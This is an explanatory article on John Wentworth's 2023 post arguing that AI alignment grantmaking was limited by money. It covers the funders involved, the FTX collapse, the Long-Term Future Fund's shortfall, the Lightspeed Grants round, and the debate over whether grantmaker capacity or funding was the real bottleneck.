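# John Wentworth's 2023 argument that alignment grantmaking was limited by funding

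## How alignment research was funded before July 2023

John Wentworth's *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) is a short post on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. It concerns funding for alignment research, which aims to make advanced AI systems do what their developers intend. Wentworth, an alignment researcher living on a grant himself, wrote that for several years grantmakers had mostly told him they had money left over after funding every promising project. In the month or two before July 2023, he began to hear the opposite. He said this was word of mouth and that he did not know whether the change would last.

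### The funders and how they made grants

AI companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic paid for their own safety teams. Most other funding came from a handful of donors connected with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The largest was Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since 2025), financed mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It funded work on AI risk as part of its "longtermist" giving, which was intended to improve the long-run future and also covered biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community.

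The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a much smaller funder. It collected donations and passed them on, mostly to individuals and new projects, and its grantmakers worked part-time. A commenter under Wentworth's post tallied the two funders' AI safety grants for 2022. Open Philanthropy made 53, worth over $70 million, with a median of $239,000. The LTFF made 135, worth about $5 million, with a median of $19,000. AI safety also includes policy work, so these figures overstate what went to alignment research. The LTFF also got some of its money from Open Philanthropy, about 40% of its income by the same commenter's figures. Another commenter believed the historical share was nearer two-thirds.

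The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, made grants between those of the other two funders in size. Its median AI safety grant was about $100,000. It usually ran two rounds a year, in which part-time recommenders proposed grants. A fourth funder, the FTX Future Fund, operated only from February to November 2022.

Applicants usually submitted a written proposal and a budget. A grantmaker then judged the plan and the people behind it, and compared them with other uses of the same money. A fund's bar was the quality a proposal had to reach, and it was seldom expressed as a number. In November 2022 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy described its bar as general guidance to staff on which requests to fund generously, which to consider carefully and which to reject.

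Funders had administrative work beyond approving grants. When the Future Fund opened for applications, university administrators filled the comments under its announcement with requests for its postal address and charitable status. An office at the University of California, Irvine explained that it could not accept the fund's limit on overhead charges without proof of that status. The fund's staff had to answer these requests, and small grants required almost as much of this work as large ones.

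### What can limit a fund

Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *What I mean by "funding overhang"*, described a flow of people willing to do projects, a flow of money available to pay for them, and a process that matches the two. Any of the three can be scarce. A fund is funding-limited if it turns down proposals above its usual bar because it lacks money. It is talent-limited if it has money left after paying for every proposal above the bar. It can also run short of evaluation capacity, the staff time needed to find, judge and set up grants, while money and good projects are plentiful.

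Take an invented fund with $5 million to give this year and 100 applicants, each asking for $100,000.

| What is scarce | What happens | What an extra $1 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Staff judge all 100 proposals and 70 clear the bar. The fund pays for 50 and turns down 20 good ones. | Ten more good projects |
| Projects above the bar | Staff judge all 100 and 30 clear the bar. The fund spends $3 million and keeps $2 million. | Nothing this year, unless the fund lowers its bar |
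| Evaluation capacity | 70 proposals would clear the bar, but staff have time to judge only 40, of which 28 pass. The fund spends $2.8 million and keeps $2.2 million. | Nothing if it can only go to grants. If it can pay for more evaluators, up to 22 more projects from the money already in hand |

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, argued in *Let's stop saying funding overhang* (2022) that a shortage of money is always a matter of degree. In his view, more money always helps, but each additional dollar helps less, and the standard a project must meet to get funded changes from year to year.

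How quickly the returns on extra funding diminish depends on the work. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) compares two hypothetical global health charities. One distributes bednets, and can do nearly as much good with a second $10 million as with the first by expanding to a new district. The other researches malaria treatments, and its second $10 million might do only a quarter as much good as its first because there may not be enough specialists to hire. Alignment research looks much more like the second charity because it has a small pool of experienced people.

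### The surplus of 2021

Todd did much to popularise the term "funding overhang", which he later wanted to drop. It means a stock of committed money larger than the available people and projects can use well. In July 2021, he argued in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* that effective altruism had one.

Todd put the money committed to the movement's causes at about $46 billion, though he warned that the total could easily be off by $10 billion. It had grown by about 37% a year from roughly $10 billion in 2015. Yearly spending had grown more slowly, by about 21% a year, from perhaps $160 million in 2015 to $420 million in early 2020. The number of engaged people grew by about 14% in 2020, to 7,400. Todd thought it had grown by 10–20% a year from 2018 to 2020, and faster before that. On his figures, spending had grown roughly as fast as the number of people, while unspent capital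 had grown faster than both. The movement was giving away only about 1% of that capital each year. At a 2020 meeting of the movement's leaders, the median answer was that it should give 3%.

Todd illustrated the gap with what he called "semi-made-up numbers". He assumed that donors employ 30% of the people in the movement at $100,000 a year each, and that they can spend 2% of their capital a year indefinitely. With $10 billion and 2,500 people, donors could spend $200 million a year, but salaries would cost only $75 million, leaving $125 million unused. With $50 billion and 7,500 people, they could spend $1 billion and salaries would cost $225 million, leaving $775 million unused, about six times as much.

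This is why he valued a strong hire above a large donation. If donors already hold more than they can place, another gift mostly joins the pile, whereas one more person who can start a large project, or judge one, lets donors spend millions that would otherwise stay invested. He had particular people in mind:

- researchers who could think of big new projects or new causes to fund
- founders, managers and research leads who could run such projects and hire for them
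- grantmakers who could evaluate them

Todd thought an extra donor would typically have to give over $3 million a year, and often over $10 million, to be worth as much as one extra person who fitted such a role well. For supporting roles, such as research assistants, operations staff and machine learning engineers, his range was $400,000 to $4 million a year.

The shortage was mainly of people who could lead. Todd estimated that about 240 supporting jobs opened each year in the problem areas that 80,000 Hours ranked highest, while perhaps 1,000 people early in their careers wanted such jobs. The number of these jobs depended on how many leaders there were to create them. Junior researchers could therefore face heavy competition for jobs even in a year when donors saw a shortage of talent. Todd concluded that earning to give, or taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income,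 had lost some of its relative value. It was still useful for some purposes, such as funding small grants to individuals, which Open Philanthropy often could not make.

Todd said he had estimated the figures mainly "off the top of my head", and they cover effective altruism as a whole. He placed the overhang in longtermist causes and in building the movement itself, but did not work out a separate balance for alignment research.

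### How the surplus shrank

Two fortunes made up $39 billion of the $46 billion. Todd's table listed $22.5 billion from Moskovitz and Tuna and $16.5 billion from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried had started. Todd noted that FTX's value could easily fall by 80% in a crash, but he still expected the overhang to last at least another five years.

Funding for alignment research grew for a while. William MacAskill's *EA and the current funding situation* (2022) cited an estimate of $24 billion for Bankman-Fried's wealth alone. In February 2022 Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which promised in *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) to make at least $100 million in grants and investments that year, and in principle up to $1 billion. Its areas of interest included the safe development of AI. An open call that closed on 21 March drew about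 1,700 applications. The fund also ran a regranting programme, which let people outside its staff direct part of the money. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (2022) described the open call and the regranting programme as the fund's main tests of how to give money away at scale. By June the fund had given roughly $20 million to AI safety projects, more than a quarter of what Open Philanthropy spent on the field in all of 2022.

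By then technology shares and cryptocurrencies were falling. In July 2022 Berger and Favaloro reported that Open Philanthropy's available assets had dropped by about 40% since the end of 2021. They explained that smaller assets raise the bar for grants, because a funder that ranks every possible grant and pays for them from the top down runs out of money further up the list. Todd wrote the same month that the overhang seemed to have gone away. He guessed that the bar for longtermist grants had been 10 units of cost-effectiveness in 2015, had fallen to 2 during the boom and was now back at 3. He did not expect this modest tightening to change many decisions.

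Four months later, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, and the company filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's leaders had resigned the night before. Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) quoted their warning of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Kahn (2022), also writing in Fortune, estimated that the money lost to good causes was in the billions.

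Some grantees had made plans around money that never arrived. Others had received theirs and could not safely use it. The administrators of a bankrupt company can reclaim some of the payments it made before it failed, in order to repay creditors, and many donations from after 11 August 2022 did have to go back. According to a commenter under Wentworth's post, some organisations left their FTX money unspent for fear of such a claim. (Wentworth himself never mentions FTX; it was commenters who offered the collapse as the cause of the shortage he described.)

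Removing the FTX founders' share from Todd's table and cutting Moskovitz and Tuna's by 40% reduces the $46 billion to roughly $21 billion. The 40% fall is measured from the end of 2021, some months after Todd's estimate, so the true figure could be a few billion higher or lower.

On 10 November, with FTX visibly in trouble, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would have to raise its bar for longtermist grants. If the FTX Foundation stopped paying, many more projects would turn to Open Philanthropy, which would then fund a smaller share of them. He also gave two reasons unrelated to FTX: Open Philanthropy's capital had shrunk over the past year, and the community applying for its money kept growing. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments, including those on AI risk, until it had worked out a new bar. It kept its existing promises, continued to make some urgent grants,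 and still expected to spend billions of dollars on these areas over the coming decades. Its review of 2022 also lists a programme for Future Fund grantees hurt by FTX's collapse.

The pause lasted until about the end of the year. Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023) explains how Karnofsky and his colleagues set the new bar. They ranked nearly every longtermist grant of the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's funders had made, by asking which of two grants they would keep if they could keep only one. They divided the list into tiers and worked out what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier. Then they chose a cut-off, using what Karnofsky called "a heavy dose of intuition". Staff would fund anything as good as the grants in the top four tiers, but would fund the fifth tier only under certain conditions, one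 being that the grant was quick to investigate.

About 40% of Open Philanthropy's recent longtermist grants by value would have ranked in the top four tiers, and about 70% in the top five. Karnofsky gave 55% as a reasonable single estimate of the share that would still get funding. He did not give a separate figure for alignment research, and he did not consider the other 45% bad grants.

Open Philanthropy was not running out of money, though. It had set the cut-off to fit a yearly budget, which it had based on how long it wanted its capital to last. Karnofsky estimated that it could roughly double its spending before it was on course to use up that capital within about 20 years. He expected longtermist spending to hold steady or rise in the coming years, even with the higher bar, because so many good proposals now had no other funder.

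## What the July 2023 post claimed and what the figures show

Wentworth worked independently on the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that very different minds would settle on many of the same concepts for describing the world. The Long-Term Future Fund had been paying for this work. Its *May 2021* grant report (2021) lists $35,000 for him, and *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists a one-year stipend of $180,000 that the fund approved in September 2022.

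### The claims and the advice

In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, Wentworth wrote that a major problem for grantmakers during the surplus was turning spare money into new researchers, for example by finding good places to recruit or designing training programmes. He gave two examples of the shortage that followed, both second-hand. Lightspeed Grants, a new, fast grant round, had received far more applications that passed "the bar for basic promising-ness" than it could fund. The LTFF, his own funder, did not have enough money for all the grants it wanted to make.

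Alignment had become a mainstream subject, so Wentworth expected both more researchers and more funders. He thought researchers might move faster, in which case the funding shortage would last until funders caught up, but that the shortage could also become normal.

Wentworth advised people with a lot of money to give now if they had held back because the field did not need it. This made sense whether or not the shortage lasted. Earning to give was harder to judge because it takes years to pay off. Wentworth thought it might become useful again, but that anyone who committed to it would be betting on a lasting shortage. A commenter objected that someone with a high income could invest the money when funding was plentiful and donate it in the next shortage, so they would only be betting that shortages would recur.

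Wentworth also thought that grants for training and recruitment now made much less sense to grantmakers, because such grants produce more applicants and funds could not pay for the good ones they already had. For example, in June 2022 the LTFF gave $316,000 to SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, including Wentworth. A year later, many participants were asking the LTFF for money to continue the research they had started there. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, considered their applications better than usual and said they accounted for some of the grants the fund could not afford. His remarks appear in an appeal for donations by Linchuan Zhang, another of the fund's managers, who posts online as Linch (2023).

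Finally, Wentworth suggested that applicants might improve their chances by asking for less. He was tentative about this because grantmakers had always told him that most people ask for too little.

### The Lightspeed Grants round

Habryka also ran Lightspeed Grants. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (Habryka, 2023) announced a budget of $5 million, with Jaan Tallinn as the main funder. Applicants could ask for $5,000 to $5 million. Habryka thought other funders' forms were needlessly complicated, so he designed one that should take only an hour or two to fill in. The short form probably brought in more applications, including weak ones.

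The round received about 600 requests, which totaled around $150 million at the default amounts applicants asked for and $350 million at their maximums. One applicant, commenting on Wentworth's post, quoted these figures from a rejection email and calculated that the round could fund only about 3% of applications.

That calculation compares the total requested with the budget, a ratio of 30 to 1. But Habryka would have turned down most of these requests however much money he had. He said he had found $15–20 million of grants that met the bar he had used in earlier SFF rounds and at the LTFF. He guessed that with more time he could have found another $5–10 million. Including that guess, only 13–20% of the money requested was for proposals above his bar.

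Habryka expected to pay out between $5 million and $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) later published the round's recommendations, which totaled $9.62 million, nearly twice the original budget. The table shows each measure of demand divided by the original budget and by this final amount.

| Measure of demand | Amount | Per dollar of the $5 million budget | Per dollar of the $9.62 million recommended |
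|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum requests | $350 million | $70 | $36 |
| Default requests | $150 million | $30 | $16 |
| Grants Habryka found above his bar | $15–20 million | $3–4 | $1.60–2.10 |
| The same, plus those he guessed he had missed | $20–30 million | $4–6 | $2.10–3.10 |

Lightspeed was therefore short of money, as Wentworth had heard, but by a factor of about two or three after Tallinn and the other funders put in more.

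The 3% figure also understates applicants' chances. The published list contains 95 Lightspeed grants, about one for every six requests. The grants averaged roughly $100,000, while the average default request was $250,000. Either the evaluators preferred cheaper proposals or they paid for only part of the expensive ones, and both would fit Wentworth's advice to ask for less.

Another commenter doubted that money was short at all. Using Guesstimate, a tool for calculating with ranges instead of single numbers, this commenter estimated that high-quality requests came to only $2–3 million, which would have left Lightspeed with money to spare. But the model's range ran from $25,000 to $25 million, or from almost no good proposals to five times Lightspeed's budget. Habryka's estimate is better evidence because he had evaluated the applications, though it is still one person's judgement by his own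 standard, in a round with about five evaluators.

The round is an unreliable measure of alignment funding, partly because it also covered biosecurity and the reasoning of important decision-makers. Its recommendations included $472,577 for FAR AI, a safety research organisation, but also $405,000 for three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism and $60,000 for a vegan nutrition project. Habryka did not give a separate figure for alignment proposals above his bar.

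Lightspeed also overlapped with other funders. SFF ran a round at the same time, with a similar pool of applicants and Tallinn again as the largest funder, and recommended a further $9.16 million. It may have funded some of the good projects that Lightspeed could not afford. Lightspeed also recommended $197,659 for the LTFF, which was itself seeking donations.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's shortfall

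At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager rates each application from −5 to +5, other managers may add ratings, and the fund makes the grant if the average is above a threshold. According to the fund, this threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 afterwards. The managers raised it in November because there was less money for longtermist work in general, and again in July because the fund itself was running short of cash.

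Bergal and colleagues estimated that the November threshold would have ruled out 28% of the grants the LTFF had made earlier in 2022. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. The fund spent about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023, and on 3 July it had $992,870 in reserve, enough for one more month. The fund put on hold the lowest-ranked 40% or so of the grants that had cleared its bar. The managers wanted to fund these proposals but could not safely pay for them, which strongly supports what Wentworth had heard.

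He is less accurate about the timing. The July increase came within the "month or two" he described, but about eight months earlier the LTFF had started rejecting proposals it would once have accepted.

The funding shortage also had a cause specific to the LTFF. The LTFF and Open Philanthropy both wanted the fund to be more independent, so Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with a temporary match. For six months, it would give two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to $3.5 million. The LTFF could no longer count on its largest source of income, even though Open Philanthropy still had plenty of money.

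Linch worked out what the fund needed for the next six months:

- Grants at the 2.5 threshold would cost $1 million a month, or $6 million. The fund's share of running costs added $200,000, for a total of $6.2 million.
- Past trends suggested about $700,000 in donations. Open Philanthropy would add $1.4 million, for a total of $2.1 million.
- This left a gap of $4.1 million.

Another $1.05 million from donors would bring in the remaining $2.1 million of Open Philanthropy's matching money, leaving $950,000 of the $4.1 million for donors to cover without a match. The appeal therefore asked for about $2 million on top of the donations the fund already expected.

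The managers differed on how valuable it would be to close the gap. Lawrence Chan, who had just reviewed a batch of AI safety applications, wanted to fund between a third and a half of them and thought the LTFF could use another $2–3 million. Habryka thought the next $1.3 million, including the match, would pay for some of the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker, but he was unsure about the value of funding beyond roughly $2 million.

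One commenter was not convinced that the LTFF was short of money, because its public statistics page showed about $2 million in the bank. The commenter wrote that a list of 20 unfunded grants worth $10 million would have been more persuasive. A fund manager replied that the balance was about $1.8 million, but that the fund had promised some of it to grantees and not yet paid it out. The fund was also still giving away more each month than it received, despite having raised its bar for funding twice. The manager pointed to a newly published account of what the fund would do with different amounts of money, which the commenter found convincing.

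### What more money would have bought

To write that account, Zhang and Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF's parent organisation, ranked six months of applications by score and grouped them by how much money the fund would need before it could support them. They picked applications at random from each group and blended their details into fictional but representative grants. The table gives one example of a grant the fund would add at each funding level.

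| Money for six months | Threshold | Example of an added grant |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Far above 2.9 | $55,000 for a computer science PhD graduate to spend a year looking for new ways in which advanced models fail |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a researcher with a machine learning PhD to spend a year on a new way of interpreting models' inner workings |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher for nine months |
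| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD graduate to try a new research area after an earlier training grant brought no substantial results |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | $2,000 for a PhD student to present an alignment paper that the managers do not consider particularly important |

The LTFF had roughly $1 million in reserves and firm promises when Zhang and Parikh wrote this, so their appeal was mostly to fund the grants in the $5 million row. These included plausible research projects by people early in their careers, but also $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts about AI into Spanish.

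Zhang described a common kind of borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who showed some sign of commitment but whose proposal the managers did not find compelling. He thought the typical application of this kind would have just cleared the 2.0 threshold and narrowly missed the 2.5 threshold. This fits Wentworth's view that a shortage of funding makes grants to newcomers less attractive, although the fund would still have funded some newcomers on a tight budget. For example, the $1 million level included $7,500 for a physics PhD student to spend four months moving into AI safety.

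The $7.5 million row shows that funding every application above the old 2.0 threshold would now have cost more than the LTFF had spent in any six months while it used that threshold. Applications had increased in number and quality, so the fund would have come under pressure even if its income had held steady.

### How the appeal turned out

In an update on 13 September 2023, Linch reported that the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million from donors, which the match increased to $3.3 million. He considered the fund "no longer very funding constrained" for about the next six months, though he said it could still make good use of more money.

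The new money allowed the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) to spend about $550,000 a month, against a target of $1 million. The fund could pay for everything at the $1 million level and about half of what the $5 million level would add. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) wrote in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the fund's bar for grants peaked around September 2023, the same month as the update. Later that autumn, the LTFF published another set of fictional grants, this time based on promising applications it had recently turned down for lack of money.

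By 21 December donors had given at least $1.75 million, enough to use up the whole match. With Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million, the total was at least $5.25 million, or about 85% of what the LTFF had wanted for six months. The managers were then able to lower the bar for grants to around its early 2023 level, which was still higher than before FTX collapsed.

The fund nevertheless gave away much less than before. Zhang and colleagues report that it paid out $5.36 million over the 11 months to March 2024, or about $490,000 a month, compared with $760,000 a month over the previous 16 months. The LTFF accepted 19% of applications, down from 37%. It considered about 75 applications a month, close to the 2022 rate, so its stricter standard for funding probably explains most of the fall in payments.

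## Replies in 2023: was the limit money or the capacity to spend it?

Wentworth ended his post by asking anyone who knew more to comment. Most people who replied agreed that money was tight but disagreed about the cause. One reported that the field's largest funder did not think money was its problem.

### Why demand outgrew the money

The most detailed explanation in the replies to *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* began with the FTX Future Fund. According to the commenter, the fund had a low bar and spread its money widely, so more projects started and more people joined the field. The commenter thought some of these projects should never have been funded, while others were good but had founders who had lacked connections or written poor proposals. After FTX collapsed, these people and projects applied to the next grant rounds, on top of the field's usual growth.

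Other commenters had come from the technology industry. One left Waymo, the self-driving car company, in March 2023 after layoffs and a hiring freeze, and ended up in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks produce their answers. Another left Amazon that year, partly because of layoffs and partly because OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March made AI safety seem more urgent. A third thought a weak technology industry might explain the shortage, since it would push engineers towards alignment and leave donors with less to give.

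The field's ordinary growth may have been enough to make money scarce. One commenter estimated that the number of AI safety researchers was growing by about 30% a year, while funding had been flat for two years. At those rates, the field would have had 69% more researchers after two years and 41% less money per researcher.

These explanations lead to different predictions, including about whether the shortage would last, which Wentworth had left open.

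| Explanation | When applications should rise | Who should be applying | When the shortage should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX's spending and collapse | During 2022, and again after November | People who joined in the boom, and former FTX grantees | When other donors take over the good projects, or the projects close |
| Technology layoffs | From late 2022 | Engineers who have lost or left their jobs | When hiring recovers |
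| GPT-4 | After March 2023 | Newcomers to the field | When the same news has brought in enough donors |
| Ordinary growth | Steadily | A mixture | When funding grows as fast as the field |

The LTFF's application figures help a little in deciding among the four explanations. Applications doubled between late 2021 and 2022, before GPT-4 and mostly before FTX collapsed, so something else must have started the rise, such as FTX's spending or ordinary growth. All four explanations fit the further rise in early 2023. The rate fell back to near its 2022 level over the following year, which looks more like a temporary rise in interest than a lasting one, although the fund's higher bar may have put some people off.

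To separate the causes properly, a fund would have to ask applicants what job they had left, when they left it and who had paid for their work before. One clue in the comments is that the Nonlinear Network, which let people apply to several funders at once, had received about 500 applications, mostly from people who had not applied to other effective altruism funders such as the LTFF. Many of them may have been newcomers, but a shared application form could also have attracted people who had never bothered with the other funds.

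### Open Philanthropy's shortage of grantmakers

The main objection to Wentworth's claim came from a commenter who had talked to Open Philanthropy staff at the Effective Altruism Global conference. The staff reportedly said they did not have enough qualified AI safety grantmakers to hand out money fast enough. The commenter added that most of the field's money seemed to come from Open Philanthropy, either directly or through other funds. If both points were right, the field's largest funder was limited by a shortage of people to evaluate projects, and another donor would not have sped up its grantmaking.

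The commenter who had tallied the two funders' 2022 grants found support for this in the averages:

| | Open Philanthropy | LTFF |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety spending | Over $70 million | About $5 million |
| Number of grants | 53 | 135 |
| Average grant | About $1.3 million | About $38,000 |

Open Philanthropy spent 14 times as much as the LTFF on fewer than half as many grants. The commenter inferred that funds might be limited by the number of grants their staff could evaluate and set up. A large grant probably takes about as much administrative work as a small one, so a fund short of staff time has a reason to favour large grants to organisations it already knows. Redwood Research, an established AI safety organisation, might therefore find it easier to get $1 million from Open Philanthropy than an individual would to get $10,000 from the LTFF. The commenter concluded that money was scarcer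 for small projects and individuals than for organisations.

Someone else thought the real divide was between applicants grantmakers knew and those they didn't. Another reader pointed out that people usually need money before they can form an organisation. If so, a shortage of small grants would eventually reduce how many organisations could use large ones.

The grant counts are weak evidence for a shortage of staff. They come from 2022, when money was plentiful for most of the year, and they would look much the same if Open Philanthropy preferred large organisations. By July 2023 the LTFF was putting good proposals on hold because it lacked cash, so more staff alone would not have solved its problem. Commenters said that two established organisations, FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety, also needed more money.

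Stronger evidence came in September 2023 from Ajeya Cotra, a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy. She wrote that she was the only person there who worked mainly on funding technical safety research. She had begun making grants in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, and spent her first few months on applicants who had lost FTX money, most of them academics. After that, she spent much of her time on existing grants and on projects that Open Philanthropy's advisers had recommended. She chose not to invite open applications because she could not have kept up with them. She said that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety, but that all of its teams working on AI were short of staff. A good technical project could therefore fail to get funding from Open Philanthropy without anyone there having read a proposal.

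Staff time was probably not the only limit. Peter Favaloro, who also made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, later agreed that a lack of grantmakers had limited its grantmaking too much. But when he and his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. This does not necessarily contradict Wentworth, who had heard about proposals that met the much lower standard of "basic promising-ness". The shortage of grantmakers continued into 2026, as *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* shows.

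### How a fund can be short of both

A commenter answered the staffing objection by saying that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its bar for grants after FTX collapsed, which is what a funder would do if money were the limit. Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* supports this argument, since a funder with unlimited money would not have needed a higher bar just because more projects applied.

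Both sides could be right. Suppose a fund has 100 applicants, each asking for $100,000. Seventy would meet its old standard, but the fund raises the standard so that only 40 would. Its staff have time to judge only half the applications, so they find 20 that pass and spend $2 million.

- If the fund hires enough people to judge the other half, it can make 20 more grants, all above the new bar.
- If it gets enough money to return to its old bar but hires nobody, it can make 15 more grants, all to projects that the new bar had ruled out.

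Applicants just below the new bar would say the fund is short of money, and its staff would say it is short of evaluators. Both would be right, but in this example hiring evaluators would help more than adding money because they would find stronger projects.

Open Philanthropy was in a similar position in 2023. It had set its funding bar to make its capital last, so it rejected some projects it could have afforded. Cotra also did not have time to look for all the projects that might have met the bar.

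One commenter suggested that the LTFF ask Open Philanthropy for more money. The LTFF's evaluators could then have spent Open Philanthropy's money, but the two funders were trying to become more independent. According to the announcement from the LTFF and its sister fund, some fund managers believed they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker thought necessary. Both funders hoped that a separate fund would support projects Open Philanthropy overlooked and make people more willing to disagree with it. Open Philanthropy's Claire Zabel also said that the money for matching donations to the LTFF would otherwise probably have gone to Open Philanthropy's other longtermist grants.

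The LTFF was short of evaluators as well as money, and the separation made staffing harder. Its chair, Asya Bergal, also worked at Open Philanthropy and planned to step down as chair in October 2023. The fund expected to have trouble replacing her, because few people had grantmaking experience and good candidates had many other options.

Sources disagree about how much of the LTFF's money came from Open Philanthropy. The commenters gave figures of about 40% for 2022 and about two-thirds historically. The fund itself reported about 45% for 2022 and said, when it announced the separation, that most of its money had come from elsewhere. The fund was in a better position to know, so two-thirds is probably too high. But the share of income understates the connection, because Open Philanthropy had also been paying all the operating costs of the LTFF's parent organisation and employed the LTFF's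 chair.

### Earning to give and new organisations

Wentworth had suggested that earning to give might become useful again. A commenter from FAR AI partly agreed, saying that FAR would still rather hire one more person who met its standard than have that person take a well-paid job and donate to FAR, but that this preference was much weaker than before. For someone who could earn a great deal and was not especially suited to safety research, the commenter thought donating might now be the better choice.

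The same commenter thought that organisations could also make their existing money go further. Some, including FAR, kept cash in accounts that paid no interest when government money market funds paid about 5%. On $1 million, that is $50,000 a year, more than the LTFF's average AI safety grant in 2022. Other savings were less obvious. One suggestion was to use more open-plan offices, but someone objected that many researchers cannot concentrate in them.

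Investing in good years to donate in the next shortage works better with assets that do not rise and fall with the largest donors' wealth. Technology shares and cryptocurrencies fell in 2022, which hurt the largest donors. An engineer who had saved in the same assets would have had less to give just when donations became more valuable.

Donors also have to know when a shortage has begun. *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency*, posted in August 2023, describes about six months of trying to choose between earning to give and alignment research. The writer had asked several people for advice, and none had said that a lack of money was a major problem. The post asked organisations to publish even a rough impression of their finances. A reader commenting on Wentworth's post had asked, more specifically, how many extra dollars, in which year, a grantmaker would value as much as a given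 number of hours of research.

One commenter had heard that rich people were approaching professors of AI safety, who did not have a good way to spend the money. Another suggested that professors could support independent researchers, who were not eligible for some of the grants available to universities. A third doubted this would work, because most professors probably had as many students as they could supervise and university rules made it difficult to pass grants on. To this commenter, it seemed easier to introduce the donors to charities or grantmakers.

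In September 2023, Marius Hobbhahn argued that capable people had too few organisations to join. He had recently started one himself, Apollo Research, and said this biased him. In its latest hiring round, he had seen enough good candidates to staff several more organisations. He guessed that there were twice as many suitable people as places for them if he counted only those who could contribute within a month, and 20 times as many if he included those who would need up to six months and good mentoring. He had no solid method for these estimates.

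Hobbhahn did not think grants for independent research could solve this, because people with families or established careers seldom wanted to take the risk. He proposed that funders give groups of up to five people $100,000–300,000 each to work together for a year, even if they were fairly inexperienced. He thought little would be lost if a group failed, since many of its members would otherwise not have worked on AI safety.

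A group of five would cost $500,000 to $1.5 million, as much as the whole LTFF spent in two to six weeks in the spring of 2023. Only a larger funder could pay for many of them. Cotra described her workload in a reply to Hobbhahn, where she also explained that Open Philanthropy had a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying for the same person's training. New organisations with inexperienced founders often ran into complications, and senior staff had not had time to work out a policy on them. The shortage of places to work therefore partly resulted from the shortage of grantmakers.

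One reader thought that most people who could found an organisation would achieve more as managers in an existing one. Hobbhahn agreed that this was true of many people, but thought existing organisations were hiring too slowly to give all of them a team to manage. Another reader noted that an organisation's inability to hire does not prove that the field lacks money, because the organisation's work might not be good enough to deserve more funding.

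### Whether governments should pay

A commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* asked why people who talked to politicians about AI risk seemed to ask for regulation more often than for research money. Wentworth replied that he would rather the field had no funding than public funding, though he thought private funding was better than either.

A critic doubted that spending $100 billion a year could slow the field down. That is more than a thousand times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2022. The critic argued that even very wasteful systems achieve more than a few hobbyists, and gave the example of cancer research, where 300 perfectly coordinated people would make much less progress than the present system does.

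Wentworth thought that even in cancer research, much of the money might achieve little. Cancer treatments fail clinical trials more often than other treatments, and he found it plausible that a 90% cut in funding would mostly remove the failures. Still, trials eventually show which treatments work. He expected a flood of public money to do more damage in alignment:

1. Politicians cannot judge the research themselves. They hand out money for political reasons or rely on whoever the field regards as experts.
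2. The money attracts people whose projects are about alignment in name only, and they soon make up more than 90% of the field.
3. Typical researchers, not the best ones, determine which ideas become popular. In psychology, for example, too few researchers knew enough statistics to recognise bad studies, and many results that later failed to replicate became famous.
4. The new majority's standards decide who gets the next grants, so people doing useful work have to get around the system to be funded.
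5. Alignment has no equivalent of a clinical trial to correct the mistake.

He also expected public money to speed up the development of more capable AI, which is why he was fairly sure it would do more harm than good. Leaving that effect aside, he was confident only that the benefit would be at least ten times smaller than the amount of money would suggest.

The critic replied that these problems came from the amount of money and the difficulty of the subject, not from who was paying. This is a fair objection to most of the steps, since $100 billion from private donors would attract weak projects too. Alignment had fewer researchers than linguistics, a fairly small field, so the critic saw little danger of the field reaching that point soon. Wentworth answered that private funders had so far understood the problem well enough to see its importance before it became popular, and could choose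 better work. The critic doubted this, because grantmakers seldom examined technical details and mostly relied on superficial signs of quality.

Machine learning was another counterexample. One commenter believed that it was largely publicly funded, and it was making good progress despite its size. Researchers could test their ideas by experiment, and NeurIPS, a leading conference, rejected about three-quarters of the papers it received. Some alignment research, such as interpretability, can also be tested this way. Wentworth replied that the most dangerous problems are the ones such tests do not reveal, and that a field that rewards measurable results will neglect them. But he accepted that interpretability could be a useful foundation for the harder work, so his reply is a weaker argument against public funding for that kind of research.

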